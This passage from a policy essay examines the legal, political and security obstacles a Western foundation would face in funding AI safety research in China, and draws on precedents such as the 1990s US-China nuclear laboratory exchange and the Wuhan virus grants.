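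*China's Overseas NGO Law and the Future of International Civil Society* is less gloomy, finding that the paperwork is heavy but that the police have been more accommodating than people expected when the law passed. The two accounts are consistent if treatment depends on the subject of the work. Sidel's paper also reports that most approved activities were in fields the government encourages, such as health, education and poverty relief, while work on legal reform or women's rights had become nearly impossible. AI safety could fall into either group. A grant for finding faults in medical AI would resemble the first group, and one for judging which Chinese models are too dangerous to release might look more like the second.

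Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026) reports that many foreign NGOs still struggle with the rules after nine years. Chinese non-profits also have to seek approval for foreign donations and international cooperation, according to ICNL, a group that studies charity law around the world. The NGO law doesn't apply to foreign governments or companies, so it wouldn't cover a body such as the UK AI Security Institute. But a Chinese university would be very unlikely to treat money from a foreign government as less sensitive than money from an NGO.

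### What a grantee may report

A foundation that asks its grantees what its money has achieved could also put them at risk. China's Counter-Espionage Law, in the version in force since July 2023, goes beyond state secrets. It also covers illegally giving a foreign organisation any documents or data related to "national security" or "national interests", which the law does not define. A test of whether a Chinese model can help someone attack a power grid is plainly related to national security. A researcher who emailed the results to a foundation in San Francisco would be relying on officials to treat this as science rather than espionage.

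Checking whether a grant had changed anything would also be awkward. In 2023, Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates businesses for investors, and detained its five Chinese employees. They later fined the firm for conducting surveys for foreigners without permission. A foundation would also be conducting a survey if it awarded grants by lottery and then asked winners and losers every year what they were working on.

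Since March 2024, organisations have been able to send data from academic cooperation out of the country without a security review, as long as it contains no personal information and nothing that officials class as "important data". Most published test methods would meet these conditions.

Technology exports come under separate rules. China's regulations on technology imports and exports, *中华人民共和国技术进出口管理条例* (2001, reproduced by Japan's trade organisation, JETRO), count both providing technical services and moving technology abroad through economic and technical cooperation as exports. These exports are allowed unless another rule restricts them. In 2020, China restricted exports of several kinds of AI, including software that recommends videos to users.

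Song and Guan (2026), lawyers who advise companies on China's new travel regulation, tell them to ask whether remote computer access, or even a conversation, could count as transferring controlled technology. A weekly video call between an engineer in Shanghai and a supervisor in London might therefore need legal advice first.

A careful foundation would want private reports, access to computer records and follow-up interviews to help it detect relabelling, but each would expose the grantee to more suspicion. If it asked only for published papers, the grantee would be safer, but the foundation would know less about what it had paid for.

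### Travel limits for AI researchers

Some of the people a foundation would most like to fund can no longer leave China freely. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Soon after, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

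The advice became a requirement in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad if the government considered them strategically important. Such limits had previously applied mainly to managers of state companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some leading academics.

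In September Bloomberg reported that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also need permission to travel abroad, even for a short trip. According to a summary of that report by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), officials plan to add more people to the list over time. The Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026), also summarizing the report in *怕都跑去美國？*, notes that there is no blanket ban and that nobody knows whether the rule covers the families of everyone on the list. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, so the reach of the policy is uncertain, but reports over nearly two years have been consistent.

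China has also published a formal rule on exit bans. Since 15 September, the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026, translated in Sinocism) has allowed ministries to stop a citizen from leaving the country for breaking export-control or technology rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The regulation sets no maximum length for the ban. Officials normally have to tell the person why, but they can withhold the reason if giving it might affect national security.

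Song and Guan stress that this applies only to people who have broken a rule, and that nobody may be kept in China merely because of their job or employer. The approvals Bloomberg describes do depend on a person's job, so they presumably rest on other powers or on employers' internal procedures, which Song and Guan treat as a separate matter. The distinction makes little difference to an engineer waiting for permission to attend a conference. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian, quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), expects the regulation's real scope to become clear only when officials start to use it.

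The limits are strictest for the researchers whom it would matter most to divert. A doctoral student can probably still spend a year in Britain, but a senior engineer who trains DeepSeek's models may not be able to go for a week, or to bring his family if he does. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious young Chinese researchers may now have to choose between a career at home and leaving before they become important. This could help a foundation that recruits early, because a foreign fellowship in safety research would give some of them a reason to leave, though the Chinese government would be unhappy about it.

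### Official interest in safety

Chinese leaders nevertheless say that they want safer AI, and they increasingly use the language of foreign safety researchers. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American research institute that fears human extinction from AI, collected this and similar statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). They include the Chinese ambassador's statement to the UN Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to press the stop button at critical moments. But MIRI was looking for encouraging remarks, and a speech to foreigners does little to commit Chinese leaders to act.

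Chinese scientists' statements to one another are better evidence. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws mostly on speeches and interviews in Chinese, many given to audiences without foreigners. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Asked later about the tension between capabilities and safety, he said that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt the spear. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory thinks safety and capabilities should advance at the same rate.

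Huang and Zhou might both welcome money for more safety researchers, but neither man's view fits well with a foundation's aim of drawing researchers away from capabilities work. Logogram also notes that Huang's academy has not produced much safety research, despite what its chairman says, while Zhou's laboratory has one of the best safety groups in China.

China also has ambitious plans for international science, which the Quincy Institute's *China's Evolving Strategy for International Science and Technology Cooperation* calls "secure openness". In its five-year plan for 2021–25, China promised to open national research programmes further to the world and support international scientific organisations working in the country. Officials say it has more than 70 joint laboratories with countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of foreign investment and construction. In July 2026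 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, through which it hopes to shape international rules for AI.

China hosts most of these schemes and often funds them. The Quincy Institute argues that China no longer wants to be a junior partner in networks that others run. A Western foundation that brought its own money, topics and judges would be offering that kind of partnership. It might do better to ask to join a Chinese programme.

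A funder may not know which department to ask for permission. The Asia Society lists the internet regulator, the ministries of industry, science, foreign affairs and state security, the police and the armed forces among those with a stake in AI safety, and finds that none is clearly in charge of judging the risks of advanced models. The science ministry could welcome a grant that the police later stopped, so recipients would need to know that the more suspicious departments had also agreed to it.

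### Could foreign money discredit safety research?

Some people who want China to take AI safety more seriously oppose large-scale foreign funding for it. They think that if a Western foundation sent millions of dollars to student groups, think tanks and testing organisations across China, officials would probably see a foreign influence campaign designed to hold back an industry they care about greatly. Officials might then reject AI safety as a Western idea, and researchers who had taken no foreign money would suffer too. These people think it is better to hold unofficial talks, publish convincing demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour, and let Chinese scientists draw their own conclusions.

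China accepts some foreign money for research, so the argument goes too far if it means that China rejects such money in general. Microsoft has a laboratory in Beijing, and in 2016 the Gates Foundation set up a drug research institute with Tsinghua University and the Beijing city government to work on diseases such as tuberculosis and malaria. Chinese scientists have also attended the foreign-funded International Dialogues on AI Safety, and nobody seems to have held it against them.

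But these examples all offered China something it wanted. Microsoft trained Chinese engineers, and the drug institute develops medicines. The dialogues cost little and involve people the government already trusts. None of the examples required a Chinese company to give up staff, and none involved spending close to $100 million on a field that officials connect with national security. The precedents therefore support modest grants for safety research but provide little evidence that the government would allow a programme to reduce capabilities work.

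A rough calculation shows why even a small risk of backlash matters. Suppose a foreign programme would add five papers a month to the 57 or so that Chinese researchers were already publishing on the safety of advanced models. Suppose also that a crackdown would end the programme and halve the existing output, a loss of 28.5 papers a month. The programme would then do harm on average if the chance of a crackdown were above about 15 percent. The estimates of the damage and the benefit are invented, but China now has enough safety research of its own that a foundation could set it back by provoking a crackdown.

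A foundation would be foolish as well as dishonest to present its grants as simple support for safety if it also wanted them to draw researchers away from capabilities work. People have discussed that idea on public websites, which Chinese officials can read. If officials discovered the hidden aim, their suspicion of a covert foreign campaign would be correct, and the scientists who had trusted the foundation would have to answer for it.

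### If Beijing paid American researchers

Americans may find the scheme easier to judge with the countries reversed. A foundation in Shanghai would offer twenty engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic three years of pay to do safety research at the University of California. The foundation would explain on its website that AI is dangerous and that American progress will be slower without these engineers.

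If China paid AI researchers in the United States to leave capabilities work for safety research, Congress would be unlikely to take it calmly, even though changing jobs is legal and the research might be excellent. Under its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department prosecuted Charles Lieber, the head of Harvard's chemistry department, for lying about his income and his links to a Chinese recruitment scheme. He studied nanowires, which few people consider as strategically important as AI. In June 2026, according to the Asia Society, the government used export controls to keep foreign nationals from using one of Anthropic's models. Officials worried enough to restrict who can use a model would also try to stop China from hiring away its developers.

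If the Shanghai foundation instead supported a few doctoral students who worked on safety and published everything, the university would have to disclose the money and some politicians would object, but the grants might continue. A Western foundation can expect roughly the same treatment in China.

The two cases differ somewhat. Americans would suspect a Chinese foundation of acting for the Communist Party, with some reason, since it would be much less independent than an American one. Chinese officials can answer that the British government runs the Alignment Project and that OpenAI and Anthropic help fund it. China is also behind in AI, so losing twenty engineers would make it harder to catch up, while the United States could lose that many and stay ahead.

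### Designs a host might accept

The Chinese government would be more likely to allow the programme if a Chinese partner paid half the cost. The drug institute in Beijing is a good model, because the city and the university had a share in it from the beginning. A Western foundation and China's National Natural Science Foundation could each put $5 million a year into AI safety and choose projects through a joint panel. Officials would then see the work as partly Chinese, and the panel would include people who knew which proposals were old projects relabelled. But the Chinese half might come from money that would have gone to safety anyway. A Chinese state agency would also refuse to pay for weakening Chinese companies, so a co-funded programme would have to give up trying to draw researchers away from capabilities work.

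Singapore is the obvious place for an institute outside China and the United States. It has good relations with both governments, and in 2025 it hosted a conference where Chinese and American scientists helped write a list of priorities for safety research.

Unfortunately, the Chinese government recently had a bad experience with AI engineers who moved to Singapore. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved there from China in 2025, and the American company Meta then agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. Beijing made Meta undo the deal and later issued new rules on overseas investment. Washinmura's *Following Manus Controversy, China Issues New Strict Regulations on Outbound Investment* (2026) reports that the rules cover cross-border technical guidance and training as well as money, and provide for security reviews of investments that may affect national security. A charitable grant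 is not an investment, but the rules could still apply if a Chinese company contributed money or technology to the institute. The travel limits would apply in any case.

A Singapore institute could probably attract Chinese professors for a few weeks and students for a few years, but it could not count on attracting senior engineers from Alibaba. If it paid them to stay in China instead, the NGO law would apply again.

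Any of these designs would work better if the Chinese researchers published all their work. Their own institution would review it first, and no foreigner would receive anything that Chinese officials could not also read. However, the institution might hold back a paper that embarrassed a Chinese company. A foundation could reduce this problem by paying for test methods and letting others apply them to particular models. Someone in London can download a Chinese open-weight model, whose trained weights anyone may copy, and test it without asking for permission.

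### Russia, Iran and North Korea

The other rival states build no leading models, so they have fewer AI researchers to draw away, and accepting foreign money there is more dangerous. In Russia, working with an "undesirable" organisation can lead to prison, and a 2022 law made it a crime to cooperate confidentially with a foreign state. In 2024 a Russian court sentenced Anatoly Maslov, a physicist in his seventies who studied hypersonic flight, to fourteen years for treason. Iran arrested Ahmadreza Djalali, an expert in disaster medicine who lived in Sweden, when he visited in 2016 at the invitation of Iranian universities, and sentenced him to death for spying. A foundation that sent grants to either country would expose scientists to risks it did not share. North Korea has allowed one exception, the Pyongyang University of Science and Technology, which opened in 2010 with foreign teachers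 and money largely from Christian donors abroad. The government welcomed the teachers because they taught its students subjects such as computer science, which is closer to funding capabilities work than to drawing researchers away from it.

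## Would the funding government allow it?

Even if Beijing agreed to a grant, American officials could stop it. No single American law bars charities from funding AI safety research in China, but several sets of rules apply. Congress and successive administrations wrote most of them to keep chips, weapons technology and federal money out of Chinese hands. In the Beijing example, a California foundation offers a Chinese laboratory $9 million to pay twenty researchers for three years.

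### Checking the recipient

The foundation's lawyers would first check whether the laboratory is on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that it considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. Two obvious partners are on it. In January 2025 the department added Zhipu, a Beijing AI developer that had signed safety commitments in Seoul the year before, and nine related companies. It said in the Federal Register (2025) that their AI research advanced China's military modernisation. In March it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose chairman had signed the open letter calling for a pause. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the academy and a second Beijing organisation had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes.

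Anyone sending these organisations something covered by American export rules needs a licence, which officials refuse by default. The rules cover hardware, software and technical know-how, but not money. The foundation could therefore lawfully send the academy dollars, but would need a licence to send it an American laptop. It could not knowingly finance a purchase that broke the rules, so it would have to make sure that none of the $9 million was spent on restricted American chips. Many foundations would probably prefer another partner. When Zhipu was added to the list, MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that the listing would damage international cooperation.

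The government can also add a laboratory to the list halfway through a grant. The law requires no warning, and the academy's listing took effect three days before the government published it. The committee that runs the list includes the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury. It adds organisations by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so one department can block a laboratory's removal.

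This makes it harder to draw researchers away from capabilities work. A grant to Zhipu's safety team would involve a listed company, but the listing would not normally apply to an engineer who resigned from Zhipu and joined an unlisted university. American rules, like China's law on foreign charities, therefore favour having engineers leave their companies, which is conspicuous.

### Checking what the foundation shares

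If the foundation chose an unlisted university, its lawyers would next ask what the foundation's staff planned to tell the researchers. American export rules treat explaining controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in California much like sending it to China. The rules exempt published information and research whose results the scientists are free to publish. Much ordinary AI know-how also needs no licence when it is shared with a civilian university.

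An American adviser could discuss a published test for deception without difficulty. If the adviser gave the university an unpublished tool from an American AI company, lawyers would have to find out whether export controls covered the tool and who else might use it. American law also bars Americans from knowingly supporting Chinese military-intelligence work, even if they contribute no American technology.

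The rules can change quickly. In January 2025 the government announced controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, and in May it dropped the rule that contained them. Then in June 2026 it used export controls to keep foreigners from using an Anthropic model. A grant that depended on Chinese researchers having access to a leading American model could become illegal within days.

Computing power raises a similar problem. A foundation might rent a Chinese laboratory's chips for safety experiments so that the laboratory can't use them for capabilities work. But in May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with restricted American technology. American prosecutors might therefore investigate a foundation that rented these chips.

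### Sanctions, tax and investment rules

Americans may not pay anyone whose assets the Treasury has blocked under sanctions, so the foundation would have to check the university, its bank and the researchers against the Treasury's list. The Treasury keeps a separate list of companies tied to the Chinese military or to surveillance. Americans may not buy shares in those companies, but the listing alone does not ban every payment to them.

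Since January 2025 the Treasury has also restricted some American investments in Chinese AI companies, and Congress wrote similar controls into law that December. An ordinary grant is not an investment, but funding a joint safety institute could be if the institute were a company in which the foundation owned a share.

American tax law also generally requires a private foundation that funds a foreign organisation either to establish that the organisation is equivalent to an American public charity or government body, or to supervise the spending and collect regular reports. For many grantees, the foundation would therefore need detailed reports that Chinese researchers might hesitate to send abroad because of China's Counter-Espionage Law.

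### Rules for public money

A private foundation could probably pass these checks if it chose its partner and subject carefully. A federal agency would find it harder. The best-known restriction is the Wolf Amendment, which Congress has included in its annual spending laws since 2011. It bars NASA, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Space Council from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies, unless Congress authorises the work or the agency certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the work meets certain conditions. One condition is that the work carries no risk of giving China technology or information that matters to national or economic security.

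The amendment does not bind private charities, universities spending their own money, or other agencies such as the National Science Foundation. It also allows multilateral meetings. But it restricts the White House science office, which would normally help plan a joint research programme with China.

The United States and China signed a general agreement on scientific cooperation in 1979. They renewed it for five years in December 2024, after letting it lapse that summer. The new version covers only basic research between government bodies, and the State Department said it excluded critical and emerging technologies, which include AI. An American official who wanted to fund joint work on AI safety could therefore not rely on the agreement for authority, though it does not forbid an American professor from writing a paper on the subject with a Chinese colleague.

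American professors who advised the foundation's grantees would also have to protect their own federal grants. They must tell federal funders about foreign appointments and support, and a 2022 law bars people in certain foreign recruitment schemes from federal research awards. In 2025 some members of Congress backed the SAFE Research Act, which would have denied federal science money to researchers who worked with a wide range of Chinese institutions. Congress left it out of the defence law it passed that December, but professors with federal grants still have reason to be cautious, because a later version could deny funding over collaborations that were legal when they began.

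### Britain and the European Union

A British or European funder would face fewer outright bans. Britain controls exports of sensitive technology, vets many foreign researchers who want to study sensitive subjects there, and can intervene in some transfers of companies and technology on security grounds. But these rules did not stop the Alignment Project from inviting applications worldwide.

The European Union also controls exports of technology with military uses. In 2024 its governments agreed to recommendations that universities and funders check foreign partners more carefully. The EU's main research programme, Horizon Europe, excludes Chinese organisations from its "innovation actions", projects close to producing something for the market. Member states make many of the other decisions, so a German foundation and a Dutch one may get different advice.

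*AI entanglements*, a study by the German China-research institute MERICS, found 36,951 English-language AI papers with both Chinese and European authors between 2017 and 2022. Nearly half had a British co-author. About 44 percent involved a Chinese institution that the military controlled or had close ties to. Many of those papers were on harmless subjects such as medicine, so a funder that screened only by institution would refuse much useful work, but judging projects by subject alone might help an institution that also trains military engineers.

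### Nuclear scientists in China and America

The United States has tried cooperating with China on the safety of a more dangerous technology, nuclear weapons. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories came to work together. Hecker directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997.

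In March 1994 Hecker visited China for the first time. He had seen how badly Russia's nuclear institutes were coping after the Soviet collapse, and wanted to know whether China's nuclear material was also at risk. At a civilian institute in Beijing he found nuclear safety and security practices "lax or non-existent". That July the State Department authorised the three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, to begin exchanges with their Chinese counterparts.

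Hecker returned in October with four colleagues. Scientists at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, suggested eight subjects, including lasers, shock waves and computational physics. But the State Department limited the programme to arms control and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Hecker thought broader scientific work would have built more trust, and he blamed the restrictions for the loss of his close ties with the Chinese weapons scientists.

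The Chinese scientists had good reason to prefer physics. In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the academy, told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related matters. The American government had chosen the subjects it considered safest, and these were marginal to most of the academy's scientists' work. AI safety funders who keep to the safest topics face the same problem.

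Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. Prindle (1998), a project manager at Sandia, describes the work in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. Scientists compared computer models of how material released into the air would spread, which could help them detect nuclear tests. In August 1997, 18 Chinese weapons scientists travelled for 28 hours to hear American scientists explain how they helped their government control nuclear exports. China issued new controls on nuclear exports that week, although the workshop came too late to have influenced them much.

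The largest project was a joint demonstration in Beijing in June 1998. It showed Chinese officials how the parts of a system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material could work together. The Chinese provided a vault, nuclear material and measuring equipment, and the Americans brought sensors, software and a computer that controlled entry and alarms.

Each country paid its own costs, and no American money went to China. At its peak the programme paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each American laboratory, or six in all. It was much smaller than the Moscow centre, and it did not try to move anyone out of weapons work.

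### How the laboratories protected their secrets

American officials knew that Chinese visitors might try to collect secrets. A group from the State, Energy and Defense Departments, the White House and the arms control agency approved the subjects in advance. A committee of scientists from the three laboratories then planned the work and kept that group informed.

The laboratories kept Chinese visitors out of the areas where staff did classified work, apart from courtesy visits to the director's office. Counterintelligence officers checked the visitors' backgrounds, warned American scientists how people might try to get information from them, and questioned the scientists after trips. Americans visiting China travelled as a group with their own interpreters and spoke only English, even if they knew Chinese. The American embassy had to approve each visit.

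Chinese institutions were cautious too. American scientists proposed comparing the tremors that mining caused in both countries, so that monitors would not confuse them with nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because the data might have let Americans work out how powerful its past explosions were.

The Americans did not learn everything through personal contact. While Hecker's group was at the Chinese academy in October 1994, the academy tested a nuclear weapon at its desert site, and Hecker did not know about the test at the time. Scientists who build AI could be just as friendly without mentioning a new model.

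### The Cox Report

The programme ended because of a scandal that began outside it. In 1995 a man walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with Chinese documents containing details of the W-88, an advanced American nuclear warhead. Three years later the House of Representatives set up a committee under the Republican Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. In October 1998 the committee also began to look at espionage in the nuclear laboratories.

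The Cox committee finished its classified report in January 1999. In March the New York Times reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. In May the committee's five Republicans and four Democrats released a public version of more than 900 pages, as the Arms Control Association's *Cox Panel Charges China With Extensive Nuclear Espionage* reported. They alleged that China had obtained classified information on seven types of American thermonuclear weapon.

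The committee also alleged that Chinese visitors on the exchange came partly to collect intelligence, and that their visits helped China identify American scientists it could target. Di Capua (1999), writing from Livermore, defended the exchange in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*. He agreed that the risk was real but pointed out that the committee had not discussed the precautions against it.

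A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that China had obtained secret warhead information by spying and had probably used it to speed up its own designs, though the panel thought direct copying less likely. The evidence that the safety exchange had leaked this information was weaker, and nobody proved that it had. The panel also saw potential value in scientific contacts and recommended a separate assessment of them.

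The case against Lee mostly collapsed. Prosecutors never charged him with spying, though they kept him in solitary confinement for months. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker still considers Lee's security violations egregious. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, the FBI widened its investigation beyond Los Alamos in April 1999 and shifted its focus to missile secrets and the Defense Department in 2000.

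By then the exchange had stopped. American agencies and Congress discouraged contact, and China cut its ties with the laboratories. In the early 2000s the American official in charge of nuclear security tried to resume it. A Chinese general asked for a letter stating that the earlier work had been "legal and mutually beneficial", but the official could get his government to agree only to "legal".

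The scandal had also humiliated the Chinese scientists. Many people in China believed the Cox committee and concluded that the country's nuclear heroes had copied their bombs from Americans. Hecker heard that even some of the scientists' relatives thought so. An American accusation that Chinese AI researchers had stolen from a safety programme could humiliate them in a similar way and make them reluctant to join another.

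Some cooperation with Chinese civilian institutes returned, including work to secure radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, but the weapons laboratories mostly stayed out. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that the physicist Hui Zhang was calling for the exchanges to resume, starting with less sensitive work. Hecker wrote in 2026 that the exchanges had still not recovered.

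### Why the Russian exchange lasted longer

American and Russian weapons scientists worked together on more sensitive subjects, and their programme survived until 2005.

| | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Letters between officials and laboratory directors, 1994–95 | Government agreement of December 1994, renewed in 2000 |
| Main subject | Guarding nuclear material and checking compliance with treaties | Safety and security of nuclear warheads |
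| Scale | Five major workshops in the first two years | More than 100 joint projects |
| End | After the Cox Report in 1999, American officials discouraged contact and China cut its ties with the laboratories | The governments did not extend the agreement in 2005 |

After 1991, Russia urgently needed to bring back thousands of warheads from other former Soviet republics and take many of them apart, which is the most dangerous time in a typical warhead's life. CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, co-written by an American participant, gives an example of what the scientists shared. Explosives sometimes stuck to a warhead's metal parts, and Americans explained that they removed the explosives with a common industrial solvent rather than mechanically. A Russian stood up and called the advice a gift.

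The Americans also learned useful things. Los Alamos and the Russian nuclear town of Sarov both had forests and dangerous buildings, so their fire departments exchanged visits. After the September 2001 attacks, the scientists added more than 36 projects on nuclear terrorism, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons*.

The programme's formal, treaty-like agreement may have helped it survive by giving officials something to renew. In 1996 President Clinton declared that maintaining the skills of Russia's weapons scientists was in America's interest. The programme continued even after the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames in 1994 and Robert Hanssen in 2001 for spying for Moscow, which shows that espionage by a rival doesn't automatically end safety cooperation.

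But neither man worked at a nuclear laboratory, so their crimes were easier to separate from the exchange. Russia was also America's equal in nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, while China had carried out about 45. Hecker acknowledged that China would have more to learn from cooperation. American politicians could therefore describe the Russian exchange as experts comparing notes and the Chinese one as teaching a rising competitor. China also trails the United States in AI, though only by months, so politicians could make the same complaint about an AI programme.

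The Russian programme ended despite its formal agreement. American officials added legal requirements to projects and became more interested in arms control than in safety. Russia grew less willing to let Americans into its nuclear sites. A joint AI safety institute could also close if either government lost interest, even with a founding agreement.

### Song-Chun Zhu's American grants

Two more recent cases come up when people in Washington discuss paying for research in China. One concerns Song-Chun Zhu, who directed an AI centre at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *How the U.S. Funded China's AI Ambitions*, Tatlow (2023) found at least $30 million in federal grants for research Zhu led. Zhu returned to China in 2020 and now heads an AI institute in Beijing.

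The Pentagon kept funding Zhu's work while he set up a parallel institute near Wuhan and joined a Chinese recruitment programme. Asked about this, the Pentagon told Tatlow that it required researchers to disclose conflicts of interest, and that international collaboration also attracted some of the world's best scientists to America.

The case shows that a funder can help build a career that later serves a rival. Safety grants carry the same risk because researchers keep their skills. But the case does not show what safety grants would achieve, since the agencies paid for general AI research at an American university. The $30 million also supported others besides Zhu, and for years the United States got published results and trained students in return. A foundation that funded safety research in Beijing would be paying for different work, but a hostile congressman would find it easier to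 attack because the money would go to scientists already in China.

### Virus research in Wuhan

The other case began with research meant to prevent pandemics. In 2014 the US National Institutes of Health gave EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, a grant to study the danger from bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth passed about $600,000 of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology over the next five years.

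In one experiment, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. EcoHealth described this in a progress report that reached the NIH nearly two years late, and said the NIH's reporting system had locked it out. In 2021 the NIH asked for the Wuhan institute's notebooks and electronic files, but the institute did not provide them. The US government later barred the institute from federal funding for ten years.

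Many Americans suspect that the COVID-19 pandemic began in a Wuhan laboratory. Its origin remains in dispute, and the case does not establish that American money caused it. The viruses known to have been studied under the grant were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have turned into it. The case does show that a funder working through an intermediary can lose track of an experiment and have no way to compel answers about it.

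This is a serious warning for some kinds of AI safety research. Trying to get the best possible cyberattack out of a model is somewhat like altering a virus to learn how dangerous it might become. Both can create part of the danger they are meant to measure. Research on watermarks or accident reporting has little in common with such work.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop funding dangerous "gain-of-function" research in countries of concern such as China. Such research alters germs in ways that could make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. A president could issue a similar order against federal funding for AI research in China. Keeping the programme small might not prevent this, because the political risk seems to depend more on the partner and the subject than on the amount. The Wuhan institute's share was about $120,000 a year, and the nuclear exchange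 employed the equivalent of six American scientists, but both became national scandals.

### Reasons to refuse and reasons to permit

An American official could refuse the Beijing grant without believing that anyone involved was a spy. The foundation cannot reliably find out whether the laboratory has moved its own money to capabilities work, or what the researchers do with their new skills. China already funds a growing amount of safety research and could pay for more. The benefit to Americans is therefore uncertain, while even a small contribution to Chinese military AI could do them great harm. If something went wrong, the Chinese laboratory could refuse to open its files, as the Wuhan institute did.

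The reply is that not knowing what a rival is doing is also dangerous. Jeannette Chu, a former export-control official at the American embassy in Beijing, argued in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, for government talks because they show Americans where China is going with AI and where it has succeeded or failed. The nuclear exchange supports her argument. American diplomats called the export-control workshop their "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear programme, and they lost it in 1999. Published safety research could also help American developers directly, whatever the Chinese laboratory did next.

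Chu added that Americans who stop talking cannot learn China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. Her argument may persuade Congress to allow contact, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a reason to watch everyone who takes part.

The case for permission is strongest when a private foundation openly funds published safety research and supplies no hardware or access to closed models. The Wolf Amendment doesn't apply to private money, and officials can say that taxpayers paid nothing. The export rules exempt published results, which are available to American developers as well as Chinese ones. If the researchers study open-weight models that anyone can download, the foundation doesn't need to send them restricted American technology. A project on watermarks or accident reporting, at a university that is on none of the American lists, would probably attract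 the fewest objections.

Such a grant would suit professors and students better than company engineers, so it would do little to reduce capabilities work. A foundation that said publicly that it wanted to slow Chinese AI might please some members of Congress, but it would also give Beijing a reason to stop the grant.
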